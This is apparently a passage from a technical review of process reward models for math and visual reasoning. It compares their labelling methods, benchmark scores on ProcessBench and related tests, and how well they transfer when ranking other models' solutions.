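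Suppose a completer succeeds 60% of the time before a step and 20% of the time after it. The ratio is 0.33, so the step counts as wrong, but a hard label based on eight completions would mark it correct 83% of the time. If the completer succeeds 10% of the time both before and after a step on a hard problem, the ratio is 1 and the step counts as correct, but a hard label would mark it wrong 43% of the time.

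The ratio is noisy, however. Zhao and colleagues drew between 32 and 128 completions per step, with more for harder problems. With 64 completions and a true success rate of 50%, a step that leaves the success rate unchanged would get a ratio below 0.8 about one time in ten. It would get a ratio below 1.0 nearly half the time, which may be why a threshold of 1.0 gave the worst result in their tests. The label also depends on the completer, since a correct step can lower the success rate if it starts an approach that the completer handles badly.

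Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the training solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Qwen, then analysed each step in writing and wrote a short Python program to check it. The team ran the program and gave QwQ-32B the output before it judged the step. Consensus filtering against a language model's verdicts removed about 51% of the solutions and left 23,000 training examples.

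GenPRM-7B averages 75.2 on ProcessBench when it judges each step once, and 80.5 when it judges each step eight times and takes the majority. Relative-progress labels account for little of this, since the same model trained with hard labels scores 73.2. Zhao and colleagues compared eight labelling rules on ProcessBench itself, and 75.2 is the highest of the eight scores. Ratio thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 both gave 73.5.

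Written reasoning matters much more than code checks. A PRM trained on the same 23,000 examples to answer only yes or no scored 60.0. With eight votes, a version trained only on written analysis reached 78.8, and a version trained only on code checks reached 69.6. QwQ-32B scores 83.7 as a critic, while the largest GenPRM, with 32 billion parameters, scores 82.6 with eight votes. GenPRM learned to imitate QwQ-32B's analyses, which probably explain much of its ability.

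GenPRM's result is also weak evidence of transfer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote all of GenPRM's training solutions and some of the ProcessBench solutions, and the paper doesn't compare GenPRM's accuracy on that model's solutions with its accuracy on the others.

### Combining a weak and a strong completer

Another way to reduce the dependence on one completer is to use two of different strength, as Athena-PRM does. In the previous section's invented example, the weak completer's labels were too harsh and the strong completer's were too lenient, so using both could help.

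The next table shows the share of steps that receive a label and the share of those labels that are right, assuming that half of all steps are correct and that the two completers' mistakes are independent.

| Source of labels | Steps labelled | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Weak completer | 100% | 75% |
| Strong completer | 100% | 58% |
| Both, only where they agree | 39% | 92% |

Keeping only the steps on which the two completers agree removes most of the bad labels, because the completers err in opposite directions. But this keeps 57% of the correct steps and only 22% of the wrong ones, so the PRM gets few examples of errors. Two completers from the same family may also share a weakness, such as being unable to continue from a method that another family's models prefer, and agreement would not remove the mistakes this causes.

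### Several judge prompts and a reference answer

In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a PRM that works on any generator's solutions. They had five models write solutions to competition problems, using several prompts to vary the style. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct split the solutions into steps and, with the reference answer in its prompt, judged every step several times under each of three prompts. The researchers took the majority vote for each prompt and averaged the three results to get the training label, so a step could have a label of 0.67.

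The resulting PRM, Universal-PRM-7B, starts from the same Qwen mathematics model as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and doesn't write out its reasoning. Half of its 690,000 training samples included the reference answer, so that it could learn to check steps against a known result. It averages 74.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.5 for Qwen's PRM. Later papers report 77.8 for the released Universal-PRM, and this 3.5-point difference between reports is larger than the 0.8-point difference between the two models.

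Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also labelled the training data for the judge-labelled PRM in the Qwen comparison, which has the same base model as Universal-PRM and scored 46.5. Universal-PRM scored 28 points higher than that PRM, and 13 points higher than the judge itself working as a critic without the answer. Better labels could explain much of the gap between the PRMs, but they also differ in their problems, their generators and how they treat steps after the first error. Tan and colleagues did not retrain Universal-PRM with one of these changed at a time. Universal-PRM may also have an advantage in format, because the same Qwen model split both its training solutions and the ProcessBench solutions into steps.

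Tan and colleagues also built UniversalBench to test PRMs on more varied generators. Seven open models from the Qwen, Llama, Yi and INF families wrote 1,849 solutions to 662 problems, and people with competition experience labelled every step. Two are reasoning models that write long solutions, and the team merged their steps in groups of five. The score is a weighted F1 over all steps, so it is not comparable with balanced F1. The table averages the scores over the benchmark's four sets of long solutions and its three sets of short ones.

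| PRM | Long solutions | Short solutions | All seven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal-PRM-7B | 66.0 | 86.0 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 58.6 | 81.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 54.0 | 81.1 | 65.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 45.3 | 36.3 | 41.4 |

Universal-PRM leads on both short and long solutions, and by more on long ones. This is some evidence that training on varied solutions helps. But Tan and colleagues do not name the five generators used for training, and some of them may be among the seven that wrote the test solutions. If so, the benchmark tests Universal-PRM partly on familiar generators and the other PRMs mostly on unfamiliar ones.

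The score also gives odd results on some sets. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B has the highest score of any PRM on the long AIME solutions, 60.0, but only 14.1 on the long AMC solutions, although AMC is the easier contest. This is probably because the share of faulty steps differs between the sets, and a PRM that rejects most steps scores well where most steps are wrong.

### The same PRM on two Hard2Verify tasks

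On Hard2Verify, Universal-PRM-7B has a balanced F1 of 60.3 for labelling every step but only 26.0 for finding the first error. The higher score could easily be mistaken for evidence that the PRM transfers well to much stronger generators.

The gap comes partly from how the tasks give credit. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4, and a PRM gives low scores only from step 6 onwards. Hard2Verify carries errors forward, so steps 4 to 10 could all count as wrong. In that case, the PRM labels eight of the ten steps correctly, including five of the seven wrong ones. On the first-error task it gets no credit, because it names step 6 instead of step 4.

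Universal-PRM's training suits the task of labelling every step. Tan and colleagues instructed their judge to mark a step wrong if it follows from an earlier error, "even if the deduction or calculation in step i itself is technically correct", which is almost the same rule as Hard2Verify's. The PRM was therefore trained to keep its scores low after an error, so it gets credit for the later steps in a long faulty stretch even if it detects the error late.

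Its first-error score of 26.0 is also no better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 32.5. The difference is too small to matter with about 100 test solutions, but the varied training solutions brought no visible advantage on these unfamiliar generators.

### Voting instead of a reference answer

A judge that relies on a reference answer can only label solutions to problems with known answers. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) replace the reference answer with repeated checking. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, and Qwen3-32B checked every solution 16 times. The label for each step is the majority verdict. From the 16 checks, the team then picked one that agreed with the majority on every step as the training example, which gave about 63,000 examples.

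Using 16 checks instead of one, with the same solutions, checking model and base model, raised the PRM's average on ProcessBench from 63.9 to 67.5. With the weaker Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the checker, the average rose from 61.8 to 65.1. Rahman and colleagues also labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels. A single check matched the hand labels on 76% of steps, and the majority matched them on 89%.

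Voting removes only the mistakes that vary from one check to the next. If each check were right on 76% of steps and the mistakes were independent, a majority of 16 would be right on about 98%. The measured 89% suggests that the checks often make the same mistake on the same step, which more votes from the same model would not fix.

Rahman and colleagues also trained a PRM on labels from a checker that had the reference answer. It scored 66.4, below the 67.5 from voting but above the 63.9 from one check without the answer. They say the answer biases the checker, which then accepts flawed steps in solutions with a right answer and rejects sound steps in solutions with a wrong one. The checker with the answer appears to have made only one check per solution, so its lower score than voting may not count against AURORA's method. Both the answer and the voting may therefore help, and a test with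 16 checks that all see the answer would show whether their benefits add up.

Unlike GenPRM, the best ScalePRM model gives only a list of verdicts. A version that also writes its reasons scored lower, at 65.7. GenPRM gained about 15 points from written reasoning, but its base models had already learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. ScalePRM started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Written reasoning probably helps a PRM only if its base model reasons well.

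### Step scores from final answers alone

*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) doesn't need step labels, but it does need to know whether each final answer is right. It gives every step the same label as the solution's final answer, correct or wrong. Many of these labels are false, because most failed solutions begin with some correct steps.

To limit the damage, the team gave the PRM a third option besides "right" and "wrong", called the buffer. For a step labelled correct, training raises the combined probability of "right" and "buffer". A PRM could satisfy this by always choosing the buffer, so training includes the buffer only at random, with a chance equal to the buffer's probability. The last step has no buffer and carries more weight because it is most closely tied to the final answer.

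Sun and colleagues trained a PRM on the Math-Shepherd solutions, with a Qwen mathematics model as the base. It averages 53.0 on ProcessBench. A PRM with the same base and solutions but Math-Shepherd's own Monte Carlo step labels averages 28.9, so Sun and colleagues' copied labels look far better.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because Sun and colleagues found the best decision threshold, 0.9, by trying several on ProcessBench. The PRM with Math-Shepherd's labels is so lenient that a stricter threshold might have raised its score as well. FreePRM's score is also unstable. It was 49.1 with 20% of the data, 41.7 with 40% and 53.0 with all of it. With 20% of the data, raising the weight of the last step from 3 to 5 cut the score from 49.1 to 35.9. The gain over 28.9 is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

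*Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains a model, called an implicit PRM, only on whole solutions and derives step scores from it. The method adjusts a copy of a reference model and scores a solution y as r(y) = β log(π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)), where π_θ(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the adjusted copy and the reference model would write y, and β is a constant. Training raises r for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. The probability of a text is a product over its words or word pieces, so the logarithm is a sum over them, and a step's score is the part of that sum that falls inside the step.

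The probability that a model writes a partial solution is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete solutions that begin with it. The running total up to step t is therefore q_t = β log E[exp(r(y)/β)], where E is the average over every way the reference model might finish the solution. The reference model thus replaces the completer, so there is no need to sample completions. Yuan and colleagues estimate that sampling completions, as Math-Shepherd did, takes 38.8 times as much computing as training on whole solutions.

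When the constant β is large, q_t approaches the average outcome, like a soft Monte Carlo label, and when β is small it approaches the best outcome, like a hard label. If half of the completions had r = 1 and half had r = 0, q_t would be 0.62 with β = 1 and 0.97 with β = 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. Their scores may therefore be as lenient as hard labels are towards steps that a model can recover from.

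Implicit PRMs are poor at locating errors. Sun and colleagues report that the two EurusPRM models, which are implicit PRMs, average 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. They fail by rejecting too much correct work, and one passes only 18.0% of correct OlympiadBench solutions. An implicit PRM scores a step by whether it raised or lowered the expected outcome, and a correct step can lower it.

Nikulkov's model, which treats a score partway through a solution as a forecast of the final result, scored higher, at 44.9. The two results are hard to compare because the models were trained on different data.

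### No step labels and no answers

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes uPRM, a PRM trained without step labels or final answers. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct reads a solution with a plus sign after each step before a suspected error and a minus sign after the suspected step. The higher the probability it assigns to those signs, the more plausible that error position is. The method scores about 13 solutions in one sequence, so the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Reinforcement learning then trains a PRM built from the same model to propose error positions with high joint scores.

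Joint scoring can give a high score when every solution gets the same verdict, so the researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about 75% of the verdicts in a batch are "no error" or "the first step is wrong".

They compared uPRM with the same Qwen model scoring each solution separately. uPRM's balanced F1 is higher by between 8.5 points (GSM8K) and 13.3 points (OlympiadBench), and its average over the four parts is 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the Qwen model. They attribute the difference to joint scoring, but the Qwen model had no further training, so uPRM's training could explain some of the gain. Training a PRM on scores for separate solutions would show how much joint scoring adds.

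The comparison model is also a weak judge, since it only assigns probabilities to signs. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averages 52.2 on ProcessBench when it writes out a critique, which is higher than uPRM's average. uPRM needs far less computation per solution, but its training did not make it a better judge than its base model.

The benefit of uPRM's training did not shrink on solutions from unfamiliar models, even though the gain came from the base model's own judgements. The training solutions came from PRM800K, so a GPT-4-based model wrote all of them. On those solutions uPRM scored 43, against 34 for the comparison model. On the Qwen and Llama solutions in ProcessBench, which it had never seen, its lead was about as large or larger.

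### Naming the type of error

In *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025) train a PRM to identify the kind of error in a step before scoring it. Their PathFinder-PRM first predicts whether the step has a mathematical error, such as a wrong calculation, and whether it is inconsistent with the question or with earlier steps. It then takes the step and both predictions as input and scores the step.

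Most of the labels come from PRM800K. Steps that people marked positive count as correct and free of both types of error. Neutral steps count as free of errors but not as correct. For negative steps, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 assigned the error types, and the team dropped any step in which it found no error. They added about 55,000 solutions by Mistral-7B, keeping only those on which the reasoning model's labels matched the Monte Carlo labels.

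PathFinder-PRM-7B averages 69.5 on ProcessBench. The version trained only on PRM800K scores 65.2, nearly 9 points more than Qwen's PRM with the same base model and source of human labels. Error types explain almost none of that difference, because a version without them scored 64.9. The difference more likely comes from neutral steps, which Qwen counted as correct and Pala and colleagues did not. This PathFinder version also had more samples, about 350,000 compared with 264,000.

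Error types helped more on the larger dataset. Merging the two types into one cut the average from 69.5 to 67.0, and leaving out the error predictions cut it to 67.6. These drops of about 2 points are similar to the sampling error of an average on a benchmark of this size.

Adding the Mistral solutions raised the score by 4.3 points, more than error types did. Pala and colleagues suggest that a weaker generator makes common mistakes that the GPT-4-based model seldom makes, and that this is useful for judging other models. The Mistral solutions also added more data and were filtered differently, so the gain may not come from the generator alone. However, the average fell to 68.75 when they increased the number of Mistral solutions to 200,000, which suggests that the extra volume was not the reason for the gain.

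### The scores side by side

The table compares the new PRMs with two of Qwen's. "Writes reasoning" means that the PRM writes an analysis before each verdict.

| PRM | Base model | Generators of the training solutions | Training samples | Writes reasoning | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23,000 | Yes | 75.2 |
| Universal-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Five unnamed models | 690,000 | No | 74.3 |
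| PathFinder-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GPT-4-based model, Mistral-7B | 400,000 | No | 69.5 |
| ScalePRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 63,000 | No | 67.5 |
| FreePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B tuned on MetaMath | 445,000 | No | 53.0 |
| uPRM | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | GPT-4-based model | PRM800K, without labels | No | 48.4 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Unclear | Unclear | 30,000 | No | 31.3 |
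| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2-Math and Qwen2.5-Math models | About 1.5 million | No | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | GPT-4-based model | 264,000 | No | 56.5 |

The number of samples predicts the score poorly. GenPRM-7B has the fewest samples and the best average, but it uses much more computation per solution than the PRMs that judge in one pass. Among the PRMs that do not write out their reasoning, the best three all start from the same Qwen mathematics model, and none has a clear lead in labels alone.

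PathFinder-PRM is the most informative for transfer. No Qwen or Llama model wrote any of its training solutions, yet it comes within 4 points of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on ProcessBench. Although its base model is a Qwen model and a model distilled into Qwen chose many of its labels, it shows that a PRM can judge solutions from the benchmark's generators fairly well without having trained on their solutions.

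## Using a process reward model to choose among another model's solutions

Most people use a PRM for best-of-N selection, where they care only whether the chosen solution's final answer is right and never look at which step the PRM flags. Final answers are easy to check, so researchers have tested best-of-N selection with generators that no step-level benchmark covers. Several teams kept the PRM fixed and changed the generator.

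Best-of-N needs only finished solutions. In step-by-step search, the PRM scores partial solutions as the generator writes them, and the generator continues only from the highest-scoring ones. Beam search, the usual version, keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step. The PRM's mistakes matter more in search than in best-of-N, because the generator never continues from a good beginning that the PRM rejects.

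A majority vote among many samples usually beats a single answer, even without a PRM. A gain over a single answer therefore combines the effects of the PRM and of sampling. A gain over a majority vote is much better evidence that the PRM judges solutions well.

### One PRM and six vision-language models

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PRM-BAS*, trained a PRM for questions about charts, diagrams and other images. They built it on Qwen2-VL-7B and trained it on solutions written by Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Each step is 30 tokens long and has a soft Monte Carlo label, estimated from completions by the same model that wrote the solution. The PRM guides a search that keeps 12 partial solutions at first, then one fewer at each step until it reaches two. The search uses seven to nine times as many tokens as generating a single answer.

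Hu and colleagues then used the PRM with four generators that had not produced any of its training data. The table shows average accuracy over the four test sets they ran for all six generators.

| Generator | Wrote training solutions? | One answer | Search with the PRM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Yes | 53.8 | 62.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Yes | 62.0 | 66.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | No, but same family | 54.1 | 60.7 | 6.6 |
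| Qwen2-VL-2B | No, but same family | 43.5 | 54.8 | 11.3 |
| InternVL2-8B | No, other family | 53.9 | 56.9 | 3.0 |
| InternVL2-2B | No, other family | 43.4 | 50.9 | 7.5 |

The generator that gained most was one the PRM was not trained on, but it also had the most room to improve. A fairer comparison is between generators that start at about the same accuracy. Three start at about 54%. The PRM adds 8.6 points for the one it was trained on, 6.6 for the unseen Qwen model and 3.0 for the unseen InternVL model. Of the two that start at about 43.5%, the Qwen model gains 11.3 points and the InternVL model gains 7.5. Hu and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to InternVL's output style, which was not in the PRM's training data. Line breaks can't be the reason, because every generator's solutions are split into 30-token steps.

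The family effect is less certain than those averages suggest. Much of it comes from M3CoT, a set of multi-step problems that also supplied some of the PRM's training questions. On M3CoT the PRM adds 14.5 points for Qwen2-VL-7B and 13.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, but only 3.2 for InternVL2-8B. Over the other three test sets, the gains for these models are 6.6, 4.2 and 3.0 points, in the same order. Models that start with equal accuracy may also differ in how much they can improve. If InternVL2-8B tends to repeat the same wrong answer, no PRM could help it much, and the paper does not report how often at least one of a model's samples was right.

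Hu and colleagues also split the training data by the model that generated it, trained a PRM on each half, and used each to choose among Qwen2-VL-7B's solutions. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 53.8 without a PRM, 62.3 with the PRM trained on its own solutions, and 61.1 with the PRM trained on solutions by its successor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These are gains of 8.5 and 7.3 points. A PRM trained on both halves gave 62.4.

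That 1.2-point gap is small, and the paper gives no error bars. The PRM trained on the successor's data scored higher on one of the four test sets, MathVision. The labels also changed along with the solutions, because each generator completed its own partial solutions. A PRM trained on Qwen2-VL-7B's data has learned how often that model succeeds from a given point, which is the prediction needed to guide a search with that model. Some of the advantage may therefore come from which model completed the partial solutions, even if both PRMs were equally good at recognising wrong steps.

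### PRMs that lose to a majority vote

Liu and colleagues tested seven open PRMs with Llama and Qwen generators on 500 MATH problems and the 30 AIME 2024 problems. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the generator, search improved greatly with more samples when a Skywork or Qwen PRM guided it. With the Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow PRMs, search stayed poor and did worse than a majority vote. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the generator, only the two Qwen PRMs and Skywork-PRM-7B worked well. The smaller Skywork model, which had worked with Llama, did not.

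Sharing a model family with the generator did not guarantee good ranking. Both RLHFlow PRMs started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but failed to rank that model's solutions. Their training solutions came from Mistral and DeepSeek models, which fits the view that the generator of the training solutions matters more than the base model. A simpler possible explanation is that the RLHFlow and Math-Shepherd PRMs are weak with every generator.

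Best-of-N usually beat step-by-step search when the PRM was weak, and search usually won when the PRM was strong. Liu and colleagues explain that a PRM that misjudges unfamiliar text can lock the generator into a bad line of reasoning if it chooses at every step. In best-of-N, it can make only one bad choice, at the end.

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested more pairs in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*. They paired each of seven PRMs with each of five generators and published full results for five of the PRMs. The generators were a Mistral-7B model, two sizes of Qwen2.5, and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Every PRM scored the same stored solutions from each generator, so differences between PRMs should not come from lucky sampling.

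The table gives best-of-N accuracy minus majority-vote accuracy, in percentage points. The first number in each cell is for about 5,500 problems from the MATH training set with 32 solutions each, and the second is for 300 problems from MATH-500 with 112 solutions each.

| PRM | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-1.5B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | +2.4 / +10.7 | +2.0 / +2.4 | +2.6 / +1.3 | +8.4 / +7.0 | +7.9 / +8.0 |
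| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | +2.9 / +9.0 | +4.5 / −4.6 | +4.7 / −2.7 | +9.4 / +1.3 | +9.0 / +1.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | +2.9 / +3.4 | −2.6 / −11.3 | +0.9 / −6.3 | +2.8 / −3.4 | +1.6 / −1.7 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 0.0 / −2.3 | −1.1 / −10.3 | +1.0 / −3.7 | +4.9 / −1.4 | +4.0 / +2.0 |
| Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K | −1.8 / +3.7 | −3.3 / −4.3 | −2.5 / −4.0 | −9.1 / −12.4 | −5.8 / −8.0 |

Best-of-N lost to the vote in 21 of the 50 comparisons. The worst loss on the larger set of problems came when the PRM trained on PRM800K chose among DeepSeek-1.5B's solutions: best-of-N got 45.0% of the problems right and the vote got 54.1%. Only Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B beat the vote with every generator on both sets of problems.

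Two other PRMs with no DeepSeek solutions in their training data, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-1.5B, made their biggest gains on the larger set when ranking solutions by the DeepSeek models. The DeepSeek columns may therefore not show a transfer failure, even though they come from a PRM that was trained on the short solutions of a GPT-4-based model and had to rank solutions by models that reason at length.

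Kuang and colleagues' majority vote for DeepSeek-7B is right on 57.0% of their MATH-500 problems, whereas Liu and colleagues report 92.4% on MATH-500 for a single answer from the 7B model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Most likely, many of the long solutions in the grid broke off before giving an answer, or the answer checker missed answers in an unexpected format. If many solutions did break off, a PRM could do well with the DeepSeek generators just by giving low scores to unfinished solutions.

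A majority vote doesn't use the PRM, so its accuracy should be the same for every PRM. But for two generators on the larger set, the published majority-vote accuracy is about five points higher in the Skywork results than in the others (65.8 versus 60.6 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example). The Skywork row in the table uses the vote from the Skywork results to calculate differences, but its cells for those two generators may be based on different problems or solutions from the other rows.

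### A familiar generator in the grid

ProcessBench has no solutions from the generators that wrote the two RLHFlow PRMs' training solutions, so it could not show whether either PRM does better with a generator it trained on. Kuang and colleagues' grid includes a Mistral-7B model, for which they cite the Math-Shepherd paper. That model is therefore probably the MetaMath-tuned Mistral that wrote the training solutions for RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, or a closely related model.

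With the Mistral generator, the Mistral-trained PRM beat the DeepSeek-trained one at best-of-N by 5.7 points on MATH-500 and by 2.9 points on the larger set, which is more than chance would explain on 5,500 problems. With the other four generators, the DeepSeek-trained PRM led in all eight comparisons, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. This pattern is what one would expect if a PRM ranks a model's solutions better after training on solutions from that model.

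The pattern depends on the selection rule, though. When Kuang and colleagues instead weighted votes by the PRM's scores, the DeepSeek-trained PRM was slightly ahead on the larger set even for the Mistral generator, 54.3 to 53.9. When they adjusted the weights to each pair of models before voting, the Mistral-trained PRM led for all five generators on the larger set, with its smallest lead for Mistral. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so a single overrated solution can decide the result. Training a PRM on a generator's output may mainly prevent it from giving a bad solution a very high score, which would help best-of-N a lot and weighted voting much less.

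### The same score can mean different things

Kuang and colleagues worked out how much each solution's vote should count. They assumed that the solutions are independent and that a wrong solution is equally likely to land on any of the wrong answers. The best weight for a solution with PRM score p is then

w = log [P(p | right) / P(p | wrong)] + log [q(m − 1) / (1 − q)],

where P(p | right) and P(p | wrong) are how often right and wrong solutions get that score, q is the generator's chance of being right on the problem, and m is the number of different answers among the samples. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

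If a generator is right 20% of the time and its samples contain five different answers, the second term is log(0.2 × 4 / 0.8) = 0, so the weight depends only on the PRM's score. If 20% of this generator's right solutions and 10% of its wrong ones score around 0.7, a solution with that score gets a weight of log 2, or 0.69. For another generator with the same accuracy and number of answers, the PRM might give that score to 10% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones. The solution would then get a weight of −0.69 and count against its answer.

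Kuang and colleagues measured these weights for several pairs of PRM and generator, and the curves differed a great deal. They then tried a simpler rule, w = logit(p) − logit(b), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and b is the score above which a vote counts for an answer instead of against it. They chose b separately for each pair, using 1,000 problems with known answers on the larger set and 100 on MATH-500. The best b for a given PRM changed with the generator.

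This adjustment helped some of the worst pairs. When the PRM trained on PRM800K scored solutions from DeepSeek-1.5B, accuracy rose from 45.0 with best-of-N to 53.9, about level with the plain vote. For RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B with the same generator, it rose from 56.9 to 62.8, well above the vote. The PRMs' scores contained useful information that best-of-N did not use. Part of what looks like poor transfer is thus a problem of scale, like the decision thresholds that no longer fit on new parts of ProcessBench, and a user with some solved problems can correct for it.

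### Step length and familiar patterns

Liu and colleagues found that, with the same generator and budget, search guided by RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B used nearly twice as many tokens as search guided by RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B. The DeepSeek PRM was also trained on longer solutions, which averaged 333.1 tokens, with 58.4 in each step, compared with 236.9 tokens and 46.6 in each step for the Mistral PRM. Liu and colleagues suspect that each PRM learned to favour steps of the length it had trained on.

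They illustrate the difference with a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 whose only digits are 0 and 2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote the solutions, and each of the two PRMs guided a beam search. With the Mistral-trained PRM, the search ended after 890 tokens with the answer 660, which contains 6s and no 2. The PRM gave the step that reached this answer a score of 0.87. With the DeepSeek-trained PRM, the search took 2,419 tokens, tried 200, 220, 2200 and other candidates, and found the correct answer, 2220.

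One example cannot show that length was the cause, and the two sets of training solutions also differ in other ways. But such a preference would hurt transfer to other models, because generators differ in how much they write per step. The PRM would rank some models' solutions partly by how closely their layout matched its training data. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem within their own system by fixing every step at 30 tokens.

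Liu and colleagues also collected other misjudged steps. In one example, a solution correctly simplifies √242 to 11√2, but its last two steps score only 0.53 and 0.46. In another, a triangle has a right angle at E, sin D = 0.7 and EF = 7, and the question asks for DE. The solution takes sin D to be EF/DE and gets 10 instead of √51, yet every step scores at least 0.90. Such misjudgments occurred both on AIME problems and on problems from MATH, which had supplied PRM training data, so unfamiliar problems are not the whole cause.

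PRMs may also favour familiar reasoning. Chen, Wang and colleagues report in *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026) that PRMs tend to select responses with similar underlying reasoning patterns. If these are the patterns of the training solutions, a PRM would favour whichever of a new generator's solutions most resembled those it was trained on. This would be harmless when the familiar approach was sound, but the PRM could pass over better solutions when the new generator's methods improved on the old one's.

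Chen and colleagues' own selection results are nevertheless a good example of a PRM transferring to both a new subject and solutions by different models. They trained one 72-billion-parameter PRM on mathematics and another on code, then had each choose among programs written by three Qwen-family models. The mathematics PRM, trained on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data, beat a majority vote in 11 of 12 comparisons and did about as well as the PRM trained on code.

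### MASPRM and GeoSolver

Two more recent projects report good results after changing the generator. Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, built a PRM for teams of language models. For mathematics, a reader restates the problem, a planner proposes a method, a solver carries it out and a verifier gives the answer, with each message counting as one step. They trained the PRM on teams of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, then replaced every member with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct without changing the PRM.

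The table compares two versions of the same tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. One version uses the generator's probability for its own text to decide which continuations are promising, and the other uses the PRM.

| Test set | Qwen team, own probability | Qwen team, PRM | Llama team, own probability | Llama team, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.5 | 82.9 | 64.1 | 75.3 |
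| MATH | 42.5 | 51.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 60.5 | 75.2 | 61.9 | 74.9 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 36.5 | 45.5 | 37.4 | 46.1 |

The two teams start within two points of each other, so differences in how much each can improve should matter little. On three of the four test sets, the PRM helps the unfamiliar Llama team almost as much as the Qwen team. On GSM8K, the Llama team gains only 11.2 points, compared with 20.4 for the Qwen team. That gap is specific to the tree search, because with a beam search that keeps three partial solutions, the Llama team reaches 78.2 on GSM8K and the Qwen team 77.5.

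Transfer may be easier with teams than with free-form solutions. The prompts set each member's role and often the form of its answer, so a Llama planner and a Qwen planner probably write more similar text than the two models would if each solved the problem alone. Yazdani and colleagues also tried only one replacement model.

*GeoSolver* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses questions about satellite and aerial images, such as counting the aircraft at an airport. Its PRM, GeoPRM, is built on a version of GLM-4.1V-9B and scores every token. The researchers trained it on about 2 million samples. Of these, 1.37 million came from searches with their own model, and the rest came from correct solutions, many with inserted errors such as a shifted bounding box.

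GLM-4.1V, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B all did better when GeoPRM was used to choose among their solutions than when they gave a single answer. With 32 samples, they overtook models that other teams had fine-tuned specifically for the kind of images tested. Only the Qwen results test whether GeoPRM transfers to another model family, because GLM-4.1V shares GeoPRM's base model.

The gains for these three generators overstate the PRM's contribution because they are measured against a single answer, with no majority-vote baseline. Averaged over six kinds of task, the team's own generator scores 65.7 with a single answer, 68.4 with a majority vote among 32 answers, and 76.0 with best-of-32 selection by GeoPRM, so voting alone accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

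An ablation gives firmer evidence for the Qwen model. On tasks about objects in the image, Qwen3-VL-8B with 32 samples scores 34.1 when the full GeoPRM chooses among them, and 26.1 when a version of GeoPRM trained without the search data does. The number of samples can't explain the eight-point difference, because it is the same in both cases.

The subject of the training data mattered more here than which model generated the solutions. Two PRMs built for mathematical and logical reasoning scored 62.4 and 62.6 when they chose among the team's own solutions, lower than the single answer scored. This agrees with the large drop that mathematics PRMs show on *LSR-Ben*.

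### Why final accuracy is a weak measure of step accuracy

How much a PRM helps depends on how often the generator is wrong and how often its samples include a right answer. Liu and colleagues report the best search result for each generator on MATH-500. The table's last column gives the share of single-answer mistakes that search removed.

| Generator | One answer | Majority vote | Best search | Gain over one answer | Mistakes removed |
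|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 | 40.2 | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.8 | 66.4 | 80.6 | 30.8 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 | 14.2 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 8.0 | 49% |

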